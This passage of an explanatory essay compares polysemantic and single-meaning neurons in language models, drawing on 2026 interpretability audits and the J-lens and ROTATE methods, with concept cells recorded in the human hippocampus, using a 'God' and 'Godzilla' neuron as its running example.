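| 2 | −3 | −5.3 | −5.3w |
| −2 | 3 | −0.7 | −0.7w |
| −2 | −3 | 0.7 | 0.7w |

When the gate is open, as in the first two rows, the neuron can act strongly in either of two opposite directions. Cammarata calls these the neuron's poles and examines them separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with a few related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

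Counting each pole separately is reasonable, since the rest of the model can easily respond differently to positive and negative contributions. But it excludes one kind of polysemanticity by definition. In the toy network that stored God as +1 and Korean verbs as −1 in a single number, each pole would have a single meaning, even though that arrangement is the simplest example of superposition. An audit by poles therefore can't rule out this kind of superposition.

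Cammarata also warns that the 90% depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it. Weak activations tend to come from related topics. One neuron in the audit responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people connected to Trump. Another responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. A God neuron might similarly respond weakly to churches and angels, which few people would count as a separate meaning. Godzilla is harder to classify, and an auditor who considered it related to God would get a different total from one who considered it unrelated.

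The Titanic neuron also seemed to have several unrelated functions until Cammarata noticed that the next word in the texts was often "boat". The audit tool had missed this because it covered only earlier text. Among the smaller sets of neurons that Cammarata checked more closely, about 97% had no arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted.

The 1.7% and 90% figures come from different models and different tests, so the rise between them doesn't measure how much models have changed. GPT-2 XL is an older model, and its neurons have no gate. Bills and colleagues scored predictions of activations, while Cammarata's audit judged whether the things that activate a pole belong together. Those things can clearly belong together even when the pole's activations are hard to predict from a sentence of English.

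### Predicting when a neuron will be active

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested prediction directly on a newer Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. In this mixture-of-experts model, each layer's MLP neurons form groups called experts, and a small program called the router chooses a few experts for each token.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero at every token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so most of what these neurons do depends on their strongest activations. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range.

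They described what a neuron does in that range by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later neurons use its output, then grouping similar cases into what they call modes. Most neurons had either one mode or one that was far more important than the rest. Two texts on different topics can belong to the same mode if they involve the same neurons. For example, a neuron that is active on both a psalm and "oh my God" would have one mode if both texts involved the same earlier and later neurons, and two if the oath involved different ones.

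Tigges and colleagues argue against counting a neuron's meanings by how similar the texts that activate it seem. They cite Murphy and Medin's 1985 argument that even a plum and a lawnmower share countless properties, so their similarity depends on which properties one compares. Tigges and colleagues instead compare the connections between neurons, which is more objective than relying on a human reader's sense of similarity. They still have to decide how different two sets of connections must be to count as two modes, and they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic even by their standard.

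AI agents then wrote a short description of each neuron. A judge model that saw only the description could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The researchers also switched neurons off and replaced their strong activations, token by token, with values predicted from the descriptions. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neurons off. They used the descriptions to write passages that activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

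The last result is hard to achieve with a wrong description, but a judge with 95% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the passages it picks if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 100 of 10,000 passages, and the judge is right about 95% of those and 95% of the rest. It would correctly pick 95 passages and wrongly pick 495, so only 16% of its picks would strongly activate the neuron.

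Comparing with random text also makes a test easy for a wrong description to pass. In the earlier invented example, the string detector was active on 120 of 10,000 passages, and all 120 contained "god". The incorrect description "active when a text concerns a deity" would identify 80 of those 120 passages and exclude 99.8% of the rest. On a test with equal numbers of active and random passages, it would be right about 83% of the time. If the test used only the passages that activated the detector most strongly, and these were all psalms, the wrong description would score nearly 100%. A better test would compare the psalms with passages about godfathers and Godzilla, which are rare in random text.

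### The neuron that adds "John"

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, start from what a neuron adds to the residual stream, which is always a multiple of the same vector w. This makes a neuron's output much simpler than its input. A neuron can be active in thousands of different contexts, but it can push the model in only two directions, +w and −w.

To see which words a direction stands for, they use the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For each layer, researchers calculate how a small change to the residual stream would affect the model's output, then average the result over many tokens to get one matrix. Multiplying w by this matrix gives a list of the words that the neuron tends to promote. Unlike the simpler calculation behind Neuronpedia's lists of promoted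 tokens, the J-lens includes the average effect of the later layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) explain in *Circuits Updates* that the J-lens is noisy because some tokens give very poor estimates, which corrupt the average.

Shone and Dunlap used this method to estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of cases. They also moved neurons' outputs from one layer to another and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. A researcher could therefore compare all the neurons that add "God", wherever they are in the model.

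The John neuron, in layer 28 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, adds "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds the negative of its output vector w. A researcher who looked up the words that w promotes would get the neuron's effect backward.

The neuron seems polysemantic if we look at its inputs, since hacking tools and the New Testament are unrelated, but its output has a single effect, which is to make "John" the next word. Both descriptions are correct, and which one matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to stop the model from producing "John" needs the output description. Someone who wants to detect discussions of hacking should avoid this neuron, because it also activates on text about the New Testament.

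Describing the neuron by its output might show what its inputs have in common. The neuron may be active whenever "John" is likely to come next, as the Titanic neuron often is with "boat". One could test this with prompts that lead to John Lennon, John Adams and John F. Kennedy. If the neuron is active for all of them, it is a neuron for the word "John". If it is active only for the password cracker and the evangelist, "John" describes its effect but doesn't explain why it covers those two Johns and no others.

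The same reasoning applies to a neuron in a late layer that makes the token "God" more likely in both prayers and articles about Japanese cinema. When the tokenizer splits "Godzilla" after "God", the model has to produce the same token for the deity and the monster, so it makes sense for one neuron to serve both. The neuron would then have the single function of promoting that token, but it wouldn't be a unit for the concept of God.

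Spanish text would help to show whether a neuron only promotes the token "God" or represents the concept. God is "Dios" in Spanish, but Godzilla keeps the same name. A neuron that only promotes the token should help the model predict "Godzilla" but not "Dios", and a neuron for the concept should do the reverse. The John neuron allows a similar test, because the author of the fourth Gospel is "Juan" in Spanish but the password cracker is still "John the Ripper".

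A neuron's depth also affects how surprising its behavior is. By layer 28 of 32, the model has little left to do except choose the next token, so neurons that track words are expected there. A neuron that combined God with Godzilla would be more surprising in a middle layer, because by then models have usually joined the pieces of a name and separated the senses of a word.

### Colorado and tornado

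Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare mode for "Tornado". This is close to the case of God and Godzilla, because the two words have similar endings ("orado" and "ornado"). But they are also connected in meaning, since eastern Colorado has many tornadoes.

A researcher could test the two explanations with words that have only one of the connections. "El Dorado" has nearly the same ending but no connection to storms or to the state, while "cyclone" and "Kansas" are connected to the weather but spelled differently. If the neuron responded to "El Dorado" but not to "cyclone", spelling would be the more likely explanation. "Bridezilla" and "the Almighty" could be used for a similar test in the case of God.

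Whether the neuron counts as polysemantic depends on how much weight we give its rare activations. It responds mostly to Colorado and only occasionally to something else, but a model could still rely on those exceptions when processing text about a tornado.

Rare modes are also easy to miss. In an earlier invented example, "zilla" followed 20 of every 1,000 uses of "God". Suppose the same share, 2%, of a God neuron's strong activations came from a Godzilla mode. A researcher who looked at 20 of those activations at random would have about a 67% chance of seeing none from that mode. If the mode also activated the neuron less strongly, it would be even easier to miss by looking only at the strongest activations. The researcher would label the neuron "God", which would be right for 98% of its strong activations, and would not think to test it on text about monster films.

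### Several channels in one neuron

Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, disagree that neurons are already simple enough. They split a neuron's weights into several vectors, called vocabulary channels, each meant to stand for one concept. Their method, ROTATE, uses no text, so the choice of texts can't bias the split.

To begin, they compare a neuron's weight vector with every token in the vocabulary, which gives one score per token. They then measure the kurtosis of the scores, which is the average of

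((score − mean) / standard deviation)⁴

Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest have almost none. For a bell curve, it is 3. If 10 out of 10,000 tokens scored 1 and the rest scored 0, it would be about 998. Neurons that other researchers had linked to single concepts tended to have high kurtosis. In Llama 2 7B, the median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers.

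ROTATE searches for a vector v that has high kurtosis but stays close to the neuron's own weights w, by minimizing

L = −λ log(1 + kurtosis) + 1 − cos(w, v)

The constant λ sets the balance between the two aims. After the method finds a channel, it hides the tokens that stand out most and searches again. It does this 50 times for each set of weights.

To check the channels, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the fitting texts activated the whole neuron significantly more than the others did. In layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 71% of channels passed, compared with 45 to 49% of autoencoder features matched to the same neurons and 25% of random ones. In layer 22, 58% of channels passed, and in the two Gemma 2 2B layers, 46 and 47% did. Removing a channel from a neuron's weights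 suppressed the neuron's response to the fitting texts and left its other responses mostly unchanged. Descriptions built from all of a neuron's channels did better than the best single descriptions two to three times as often as they did worse.

These results are good evidence that one short label leaves out a lot of what activates a neuron. They don't show that neurons have 50 meanings, because the researchers chose how many searches to run. Hiding tokens after each search also makes the method more likely to split related ideas. If the first channel of a religious neuron featured "God" and "Gods", the method would hide those tokens in the next round and might find "Lord", then "Jesus". An auditor like Cammarata would count all three as one meaning with variations.

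A neuron can also have many input channels and still add only one thing to the residual stream. The John neuron could have separate input channels for hacking and for the Gospels without conflicting with Shone and Dunlap's result, which concerns outputs. Unrelated output channels would conflict with it if they were common, because a neuron adds its whole output vector every time it is active.

### The choice of texts and models

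The other 2026 results depend on the texts researchers used. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) points out that interpretability is meant to anticipate a model's behavior in situations nobody has seen. testingthewaters proposes tests on gibberish, malicious prompts, patterns the model has to learn from the prompt, and "glitch tokens", which cause strange behavior because the model rarely met them in training. The post's proposed minimum standard is that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would.

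This is a hard standard for a God neuron to meet. Anyone can see that a prompt is about Godzilla, so a neuron that only indicates this adds no information. It would be more useful if its activation showed that the model was treating an article about Godzilla as religious.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they output, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, though usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Since a keyword search only matches strings, the neurons must be responding to more than spelling. Their output vectors also steered the models' behavior about as well as vectors trained for that purpose.

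The claim that few neurons matter at any one time also depends on the model. With the same 2.9% limit on extra error, inneratom-ai found that larger models needed more neurons per token in Gemma 3 and in three other families of ordinary, non-expert models:

| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
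| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons fell in every model family, which suggests that each neuron is becoming more specialized. But the number of neurons rose, so anyone who traces a prediction neuron by neuron has more of them to examine.

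Tigges and colleagues' figure of 7.8% excludes one expert, which they left untouched because it is active on every token. With that expert included, inneratom-ai calculates that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. If the neurons are ranked all together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons in the experts looked unusually selective only on the tokens that the router had sent them. Sorting the same tokens with a standard clustering algorithm made the neurons look almost as selective. For example, if a router sends mostly religious text to one expert, a neuron there that responds to any capitalized name would look like a neuron for God, Jesus and Moses, because it would rarely receive text about Microsoft. The Qwen model that Tigges and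 colleagues studied may be less affected, since its router's choices depend less on which token it is sorting, but inneratom-ai has not yet tested it.

A small rise in average error can also hide large errors on rare words. Suppose "God" begins "Godzilla" 20 times in a million tokens, and removing weak activations raises the error on each "zilla" from 1 to 8. This would raise the average error over the million tokens by 0.00014, or 0.007% if the average started at 2. A model could therefore lose its ability to predict "Godzilla" while its average error stayed far below the 2.9% limit.

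### Many neurons for one fact

Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, a model could still need many neurons to represent a single concept. When Shone and Dunlap tried to make a model get a fact wrong, they usually had to alter a large number of neurons. Most of these neurons represented something related to the fact, so a researcher can still interpret them one at a time. The Texas circuit similarly has separate neurons for places in Texas, for statehood and for capitals.

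Here, the model combines units that each stand for something a person could name. In the distributed representations that Hinton and Smolensky described, the meaning is in the pattern across units, and a single unit may stand for nothing nameable. This arrangement is closer to the scheme with several narrow units, except that the units cover different parts of a fact instead of different uses of a word.

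When asked who created heaven and earth in Genesis, a model might use neurons for the Bible, creation, beginnings and the word "God". Silencing the neuron for the word "God" might make the model answer "the Lord" instead. This would suggest that the neuron only helped the model choose the word and did not carry the whole concept of God.

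## Concept cells in the human brain

Neuroscientists can record single neurons in some hospital patients, though they can't silence chosen neurons in a person's brain. A few of the recorded neurons, which researchers call concept cells, respond to one person, place or thing in almost any form. The best-known examples come from the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in each side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. People need this region to form new memories.

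### How researchers record single neurons

When medication doesn't control a person's epilepsy, surgeons may be able to remove the tissue where the seizures start. To find it, they place thin electrodes deep in the brain and monitor the patient for about a week. Microwires that stick out a few millimeters from the tips of these electrodes pick up the impulses, or spikes, of nearby neurons (Quian Quiroga, 2019, *Plugging in to Human Memory*).

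One wire often picks up spikes from several neurons, so software sorts the spikes by their shape. Researchers report a "single unit" if the software can isolate one neuron, and a "multi-unit" if it can't fully separate several. Poor sorting can make a neuron look polysemantic. Before sorting, one wire in the amygdala seemed to respond to five celebrities. After sorting, one unit responded only to Jennifer Lopez, a second mainly to Sandra Bullock, and a third to Kris Kristofferson, Kenny Rogers and Mel Gibson. Kristofferson and Rogers are both country singers, and Gibson made a film with Kristofferson.

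Doctors decide where the electrodes go, so most recordings come from the medial temporal lobe, a common source of seizures. A session lasts about half an hour, long enough to show roughly 100 pictures several times each. Most neurons in this region respond to very few pictures, so researchers begin with a screening session that includes pictures related to the patient's interests, then use the ones that neurons responded to in later experiments. Epilepsy probably doesn't explain the results, since neurons far from the source of the seizures respond similarly.

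### One person in many photographs

*Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues, 2005) made these neurons famous. The researchers recorded 993 units (343 of them single units) in eight patients. They counted a unit as responsive if, for at least one picture, its median number of spikes between 0.3 and 1 second after the picture appeared was at least two and exceeded the unit's baseline by five standard deviations. 132 units met this strict criterion, and on average each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures.

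To test invariance, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had activated a unit during screening. They scored how well the unit's response separated these pictures from all the others, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They repeated the calculation for 99 random sets of pictures. A unit passed only if its score was higher for the real set than for all 99 random ones, and 51 units passed.

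One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself and to none of the other 80 pictures, which included some of her with Brad Pitt. Another responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her and the written words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of her dressed as Catwoman but not to other images of Catwoman, so it was responding to the actress rather than the costume. Eight of the 132 responsive units responded to a person or thing and to its written name, but to no other name.

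The study's only religious example is the Baha'i Temple, a house of worship. A unit in another patient responded to pictures of the temple and the Sydney Opera House, and to the words "Sydney Opera". The patient had identified both buildings as the opera house. A researcher who didn't know this might have concluded that the unit combined two unrelated concepts, or that it responded to a style of architecture. In a test with "god", patients would likewise have to say what they thought each picture showed.

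*Explicit Encoding of Multimodal Percepts by Single Neurons in the Human Brain* (2009) reports later recordings in which some neurons responded to the same person in pictures, in writing and in speech. *An extension of the localist representation theory* quotes two cases from it. A neuron in the hippocampus responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name, and more weakly to the actress Whoopi Goldberg. A neuron in the entorhinal cortex, next to the hippocampus, responded to Saddam Hussein in all three forms and to nothing else in the session. Such responses can develop within a day or two. For example, one patient had a neuron that responded to Arne, a researcher who was running the experiments.

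This invariance has limits. According to Quian Quiroga, about half of the neurons in the hippocampus that respond to a person's picture also respond to the person's name, compared with 20 to 30% in the amygdala. Smells can activate such neurons too. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* describes a neuron that responded to the smell of liquorice, a picture of it and its written name. The neuron also responded to the smell of anise, an ingredient of liquorice candy.

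The role of these neurons in recognition is less clear than their responses suggest. Quian Quiroga and colleagues note that people who have lost parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides can generally still perceive pictures normally but have trouble forming new memories. A person without these neurons could therefore probably still recognize Jennifer Aniston. If there is a neuron for God in the hippocampus, it may help people remember things about God without being necessary for understanding the word.

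### How many things one neuron responds to

A patient knows far more than 100 things, so a neuron that responds to one person out of 100 pictures may also respond to something that wasn't shown. It isn't necessarily a grandmother cell, which would respond to only one concept. Quian Quiroga and colleagues doubted that any of their neurons had only one concept, partly because some responded to two people. They also thought they would be unlikely to find a neuron's only concept within half an hour.

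A rough calculation supports the view that these neurons can each respond to more than one thing. Suppose that a patient knows 10,000 things, that each neuron responds to exactly one, and that researchers show 88 of them at random. Each neuron then has a 0.88% chance of responding to something, so about 13 of 1,425 units should respond. In a data set of that size, about 270 did. The researchers chose pictures that the patients would know well, which raises the expected number, but probably not by a factor of 20.

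Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this argument into an estimate from those 1,425 units, which came from 34 sessions with 11 patients. They wanted to know the sparseness a, the share of all the things a person knows that activate a typical neuron. If a neuron has sparseness a, the probability that it responds to exactly s out of S pictures is

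P(s) = C(S, s) × a^s × (1 − a)^(S − s)

C(S, s) is the number of ways to choose s pictures from S. The researchers treated every value of the sparseness a between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then used Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each value was given the neuron's responses. For a neuron that responds to one picture out of 100, the most likely value is 1%, but the average over all possible values, weighted by probability, is about 2%. For a neuron that responds to none, the most likely value is zero and the average is about 1%. We can therefore learn little from one neuron, because 100 pictures are too few to distinguish a sparseness of 0.1% from zero.

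Waydo and colleagues got more information by analyzing each session as a whole. They counted how many pictures activated at least one recorded unit, which also takes the silent units into account. The estimate averaged 0.54% over the 34 sessions, or 1.2% with a looser criterion for a response. They concluded that the true value is probably between 0.2% and 1%.

The last step is multiplication:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
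|---|---|---|
| How many things activate one neuron? | 0.54% of the 10,000 to 30,000 objects an adult recognizes | About 50 to 150 |
| How many neurons respond to one thing? | 0.54% of about a billion neurons in both medial temporal lobes | About 5 million |

If God is a typical case, about 5 million neurons in this region respond to the concept of God, and each also responds to dozens of other things. A recording session with 42 units, the average in these data, would have about a 20% chance of including at least one of these neurons, and ten such sessions would have about a 90% chance.

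Waydo and colleagues consider their figure an upper bound. An electrode may have more than 100 neurons within its range, but researchers usually identify only one to five, because the others stay silent. Patients also see pictures of familiar things, which may activate more neurons than unfamiliar things. The figure could also be too low, because some silent neurons may have a different function and shouldn't count. Leaving out half of them raises the estimate to 0.9%.

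A bigger problem is the assumption that all neurons have the same sparseness. At 0.54%, about 16 of the 42 units in an average session should respond to at least one picture, but only about 8 did. The responses were concentrated in fewer neurons than the model predicts. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, tested the assumption on a later data set and found that a single sparseness fitted it extremely badly. Two groups of neurons fitted the hippocampus well:

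| Group | Share of neurons | Share of things that activate each neuron | Out of 10,000 things |
|---|---|---|---|
| More responsive | 7% | 2.6% | 260 |
| Almost silent | 93% | 0.1% | 10 |

The neurons in published examples are therefore a very biased sample. With 100 pictures, a neuron in the first group has about a 93% chance of responding to at least one, and a neuron in the second group has about a 10% chance. The first group would therefore supply about 42% of the responsive neurons, even though it contains only 7% of all neurons. A typical neuron in the hippocampus could be much closer to a grandmother cell than the average suggests, though it would still respond to ten things rather than one. The model fitted some neighboring regions less well, so the two groups may be a simplification.

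### The dispute over grandmother cells

Whether these numbers rule out grandmother cells depends on the definition. The psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued in 2009 that neuroscientists had rejected the idea because they defined it too strictly. In some psychological models of reading, each word has its own unit. The unit for "blur" becomes slightly active when the input is "blue", but psychologists still treat it as the unit for "blur" alone. By the same reasoning, a neuron that responds strongly to Oprah Winfrey and weakly to Whoopi Goldberg could represent Winfrey alone.

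Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and Gabriel Kreiman replied in 2010 that real data don't divide neatly into grandmother cells, localist codes and distributed codes. They preferred to place these on one continuum and measure how sparse a code is. In another reply, James McClelland, who co-wrote the 1986 chapter on distributed representations, and David Plaut argued that the localist view has a deeper difficulty in specifying which things get their own units.

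A neuron that responds strongly to God and weakly to Zeus, for instance, could represent either God or gods in general. Bowers's argument works best when the weaker responses are to similar things, as with "blur" and "blue". It works less well for a neuron that responds equally strongly to two people, or to a person and an object. Quian Quiroga and colleagues found eight such units among their 51.

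*A theory of the brain*, which defends localist codes, mentions one neuron that responded to a spider and a snake but to no other animals, and another that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmarks. As with Murphy and Medin's plum and lawnmower, inventing a broader concept to cover each pair, such as frightening animals or European towers, is too easy to count as evidence that the neuron represents that concept.

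### Neurons that respond to related things

The Jennifer Aniston neuron also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*, according to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*. De Falco, Ison and colleagues (2016), in *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web*, tested whether such pairs are coincidences. After recording sessions with 12 patients, they asked each patient to rate how closely 10 to 15 of the pictures were related. One neuron had responded to three of a patient's relatives and two celebrities, and the patient considered both celebrities related to one of those relatives. Across the single neurons that responded to more than one picture, patients rated pairs of pictures that both activated the neuron as more closely related than pairs in which only one picture did.

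Patients can't rate the thousands of possible pairs in a session, so the researchers also used web searches to measure how closely two names were associated. Names scored high if they appeared together on many pages relative to how often each appeared alone. The result held for 261 units from 49 patients. Neither visual similarity nor fame could explain it. Broad categories couldn't either, because actors who activated the same neuron were more closely associated than other pairs of actors.

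Another possibility is that a neuron represents only Aniston, and responds to a picture of Kudrow because it reminds the patient of Aniston. De Falco and colleagues think this is unlikely because the neurons responded after about 253 milliseconds on average, compared with 409 milliseconds in an earlier experiment in which patients deliberately recalled a picture after a cue.

In one model of concept cells, different pictures of Luke Skywalker from *Star Wars* activate nearly the same set of neurons. Yoda activates another set, a small part of which also responds to Luke. This overlap could let the thought of one character bring up the other, but it has to stay small, because otherwise the two would be hard to tell apart.

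In the data, a neuron that responded to one thing had about a 4% chance of also responding to a closely related thing, and less than a 1% chance of responding to an unrelated one. New associations have a larger effect at first. *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain* (Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried, 2015) describes an experiment in which patients saw invented scenes of a person at a landmark. About 40% of the neurons that had responded to only the person or only the landmark began to respond to the other within a few trials. This is much higher than the 4% for closely related things, so most of these new responses presumably fade if the association doesn't remain important.

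These percentages are consistent with concept cells combining unrelated things, as polysemantic neurons in language models do. Suppose a patient knows 10,000 things, 100 of them closely related to God, and a neuron that responds to God also responds to 0.5% of the unrelated things. It would respond to about four of the related things and about 50 of the unrelated ones. Some of those 50 may have a personal connection to God that a web search can't detect, such as a hymn the patient heard at a wedding. But most of what the neuron responds to could still have no obvious relation to God.

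### A neuron for God and the name "Godzilla"

None of these studies reports a neuron for God or any other deity. This is weak evidence that such neurons don't exist, because the pictures mostly showed celebrities, relatives, landmarks, animals and objects. De Falco and colleagues recorded a neuron that responded to both Superman and Mr. Incredible, so neurons can respond to beings that nobody has met.

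A concept cell for God would be harder to identify than one for Jennifer Aniston. Researchers can show seven photographs of Aniston in different clothes, but for God they would need paintings, symbols, names and descriptions. A neuron that responds to Michelangelo's painting of the creation of Adam might represent God, Michelangelo, Rome or old men with beards. Names would be more useful than paintings. A neuron would be a good candidate if it responded to "God", "the Almighty" and "the creator of heaven and earth", in writing and in speech, but not to "Michelangelo".

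If such a neuron follows the pattern in De Falco and colleagues' data, it has about a 4% chance of also responding to Jesus and less than a 1% chance of responding to Godzilla. Godzilla should share more neurons with King Kong than with God. These predictions assume that a similar sound or spelling doesn't count as an association. De Falco and colleagues ruled out similarity between pictures but didn't test similarity between names.

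In *Single Neuron Coding of Identity*, Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) argue that neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus, tend not to represent sensory features, and that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, supplies those details when a person remembers something. The sound "god" is a sensory feature in this sense, so a neuron that tracks the sound rather than its meaning is more likely to be in the areas that process speech and print than in the hippocampus.

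A picture of Godzilla would distinguish the two explanations because it contains no letters. A neuron that responds to the sound should fire for the spoken name "Godzilla" but not for the picture. A neuron that connects the monster with deities should fire for both, and also for the name "Gojira". A neuron that represents only God should fire for none of them. Researchers can't run this test on language models that read only text, but they could replace the picture with a description that never uses the name.

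The results could also differ between patients. Some may associate Godzilla with gods because they remember that the islanders in the 1954 film worship the monster, or because they once noticed the "god" in "Godzilla". Researchers would have to ask each patient, since De Falco and colleagues found that patients' own ratings matched their neurons' responses better than the web scores did.

Researchers testing whether a neuron for God also responds to Godzilla would have to avoid creating that association through the task itself. *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Thirty-three of them responded, after a delay, to a picture of something else when the patient had to compare it with the neuron's own concept. If a patient has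 to decide whether God or Godzilla is more powerful, a neuron for God could respond to a picture of Godzilla simply because the patient is thinking about God.

### Similar patterns for similar things

These examples describe individual neurons that researchers picked out because they responded most clearly. *Representation of abstract semantic knowledge in populations of human single neurons* (Reber, Bausch and colleagues, 2019) instead looked at all 4,917 units recorded in 25 patients. Every patient saw the same 100 pictures, ten from each of ten categories such as birds, fruit, furniture and musical instruments.

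By the usual criterion, 785 units responded to at least one picture, and 57% of the responsive hippocampal units responded to exactly one. The researchers then described each picture by a list of numbers, one per unit, that measured how far the unit's firing rose above or fell below its baseline. They compared pictures by correlating their lists, much as one compares two activation patterns in a language model.

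Pictures from the same category evoked more similar patterns of firing, even though many individual neurons were so selective. Related categories also had similar patterns. In the amygdala, fruit and prepared food formed one cluster, and birds, insects and wild animals formed another. In the hippocampus, natural things were also separate from artificial ones. Physical similarity between the pictures didn't explain these groups. Even units that didn't meet the criterion for a response showed the same groups, so small changes in firing that researchers usually ignore carry information about categories.

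Reber and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognize categories from half of the pictures, and it worked well on the other half. When they trained it to identify individual pictures, it confused members of the same category more often than members of different categories. The generalization to new pictures resembles the advantage that Hinton and colleagues claimed for distributed representations, in which what a network learns about chimpanzees extends to gorillas. The drawback is also the same, since similar things are easier to mix up.

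The set included no deities, but the result suggests that God and Zeus could have similar overall patterns because of many weak responses, even if no highly selective neuron responds to both. Godzilla's pattern might be closer to those of animals or film characters. A researcher who recorded only the most selective neurons would see three separate concepts and miss the similarity between God and Zeus.

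### Whether context changes the response

A neuron for God could respond whenever God is mentioned or only in certain stories. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested this using people familiar to nine patients. Each patient learned four short stories, two about each of two people. In one story, the speaker meets Jackie Chan at the Iguazu Waterfalls at Christmas. The patients later retold each story after seeing a picture showing when it took place.

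Of 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala, 33 responded more to one person (or, in five cases, one place) than to the other. Only one of the 33 responded differently in the two stories about its preferred person or place. The researchers could test 22 of these units during retelling, and none responded differently between the stories. Using all units combined, a computer program identified the person 84% of the time and the story 46% of the time. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time for each.

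A concept cell for God should respond about equally to God in the garden of Eden and God on Mount Sinai. It should probably also respond to pronouns that refer to God. In a 2024 experiment by Dijksterhuis and colleagues, patients read short texts while the researchers recorded neurons in the hippocampus. Neurons that had responded to a noun became active again at a later pronoun, such as "she", that referred to the same person. If a neuron for God responded to "He" in a psalm, that would be good evidence that it responds to the referent and not the word, since "He" and "God" share no letters.

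Other recordings suggest that some neurons do respond to a particular scene as a whole. Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, asked patients to imagine a scene that linked an animal with two other pictures, such as a face and a place. Later the patients saw the animal again and were asked to recall the other two pictures. In the first experiment, 136 of 585 neurons in the hippocampus were unusually active both when the patient first imagined a particular scene and when they remembered it. Most of these neurons did this for only one scene.

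The 136 neurons probably include many false positives, because each neuron could qualify on any scene. But the number was significantly higher than when the researchers shuffled the scenes. A second experiment, which screened out neurons that responded to the pictures themselves, gave a similar result. The results may differ from Rey and colleagues' because the tasks were different. Kolibius and colleagues' patients imagined each scene once, whereas Rey and colleagues' patients went through the same stories 10 to 15 times. If a researcher tested a neuron only on the burning bush, they could easily mistake a response to that one scene for a response to God.

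The largest of these experiments used questions as the context. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. On each trial, the patient read one of five questions, such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?", then saw two pictures in turn and chose the one that fitted the question better. The researchers tested whether each neuron's activity during the pictures depended on the picture, the question or a specific combination of the two:

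| Activity depends on | Neurons | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The picture | 597 | Responds to a biscuit, whatever the question |
| The question | 200 | Responds to any picture after "Older?" |
| Both, separately | 73 (included in both rows above) | Responds to a hamburger, and more strongly after "Last seen in real life?" |
| A specific combination | 50 (some also in the rows above) | Responds to a train, but only after "Brighter image?" |

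About three neurons would have passed the test for questions by chance. Most of the neurons that responded to the picture were unaffected by the question, which agrees with Rey and colleagues' findings. But Bausch and colleagues found many neurons that responded to the context, while Rey and colleagues found almost none. One likely reason is that a question changes what the patient has to do with a picture, whereas the stories only changed the circumstances in which a person appeared.

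The two groups of neurons seem to work together. After the patients did the task, activity in picture neurons in the entorhinal cortex predicted activity in question neurons in the hippocampus tens of milliseconds later. Bausch and colleagues suggest that the brain remembers a thing in its context through the joint activity of both groups, without a separate neuron for every combination. With five questions and four pictures, separate neurons would have to cover 20 combinations instead of nine items.

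The same arrangement could let one set of neurons respond to God in a prayer, a theology lecture and a joke, while other neurons respond to the kind of occasion. But in both context experiments, the person or picture stayed the same and only the story or question changed, so neither shows how a concept cell responds when a familiar word has a different meaning, as in "oh my God" or "guitar god".

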